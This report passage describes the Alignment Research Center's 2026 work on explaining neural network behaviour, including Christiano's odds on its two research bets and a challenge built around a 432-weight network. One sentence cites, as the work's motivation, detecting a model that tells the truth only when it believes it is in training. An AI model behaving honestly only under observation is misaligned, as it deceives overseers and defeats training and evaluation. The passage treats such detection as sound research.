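In 2026, Alignment Research Center (ARC) staff were more enthusiastic about the mathematics and open about their difficulties with trained networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that solving concrete problems about sampling has clarified the larger plan, and that earlier public descriptions leave out much of what is now central. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) calls matching sampling on the tiny trained networks "surprisingly difficult".

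Christiano, who had been advising governments and AI developers, returned as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he assesses two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation reliably does has an explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because success could let researchers detect, for instance, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

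He does not say how the experiments changed these odds, and he gives no earlier figure for comparison. But the results fit his division fairly well. The random networks and the 10-weight network support the first bet a little, while the 432-weight network counts against the second, because it was easy to train but several researchers have failed to explain it.

Christiano calls the plan falsifiable and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. The Center's published challenge makes this forecast easier to judge than most in alignment. To meet the challenge, a method must estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The challenge tests the method on noisy copies of the network so that nobody can succeed with one lucky guess.
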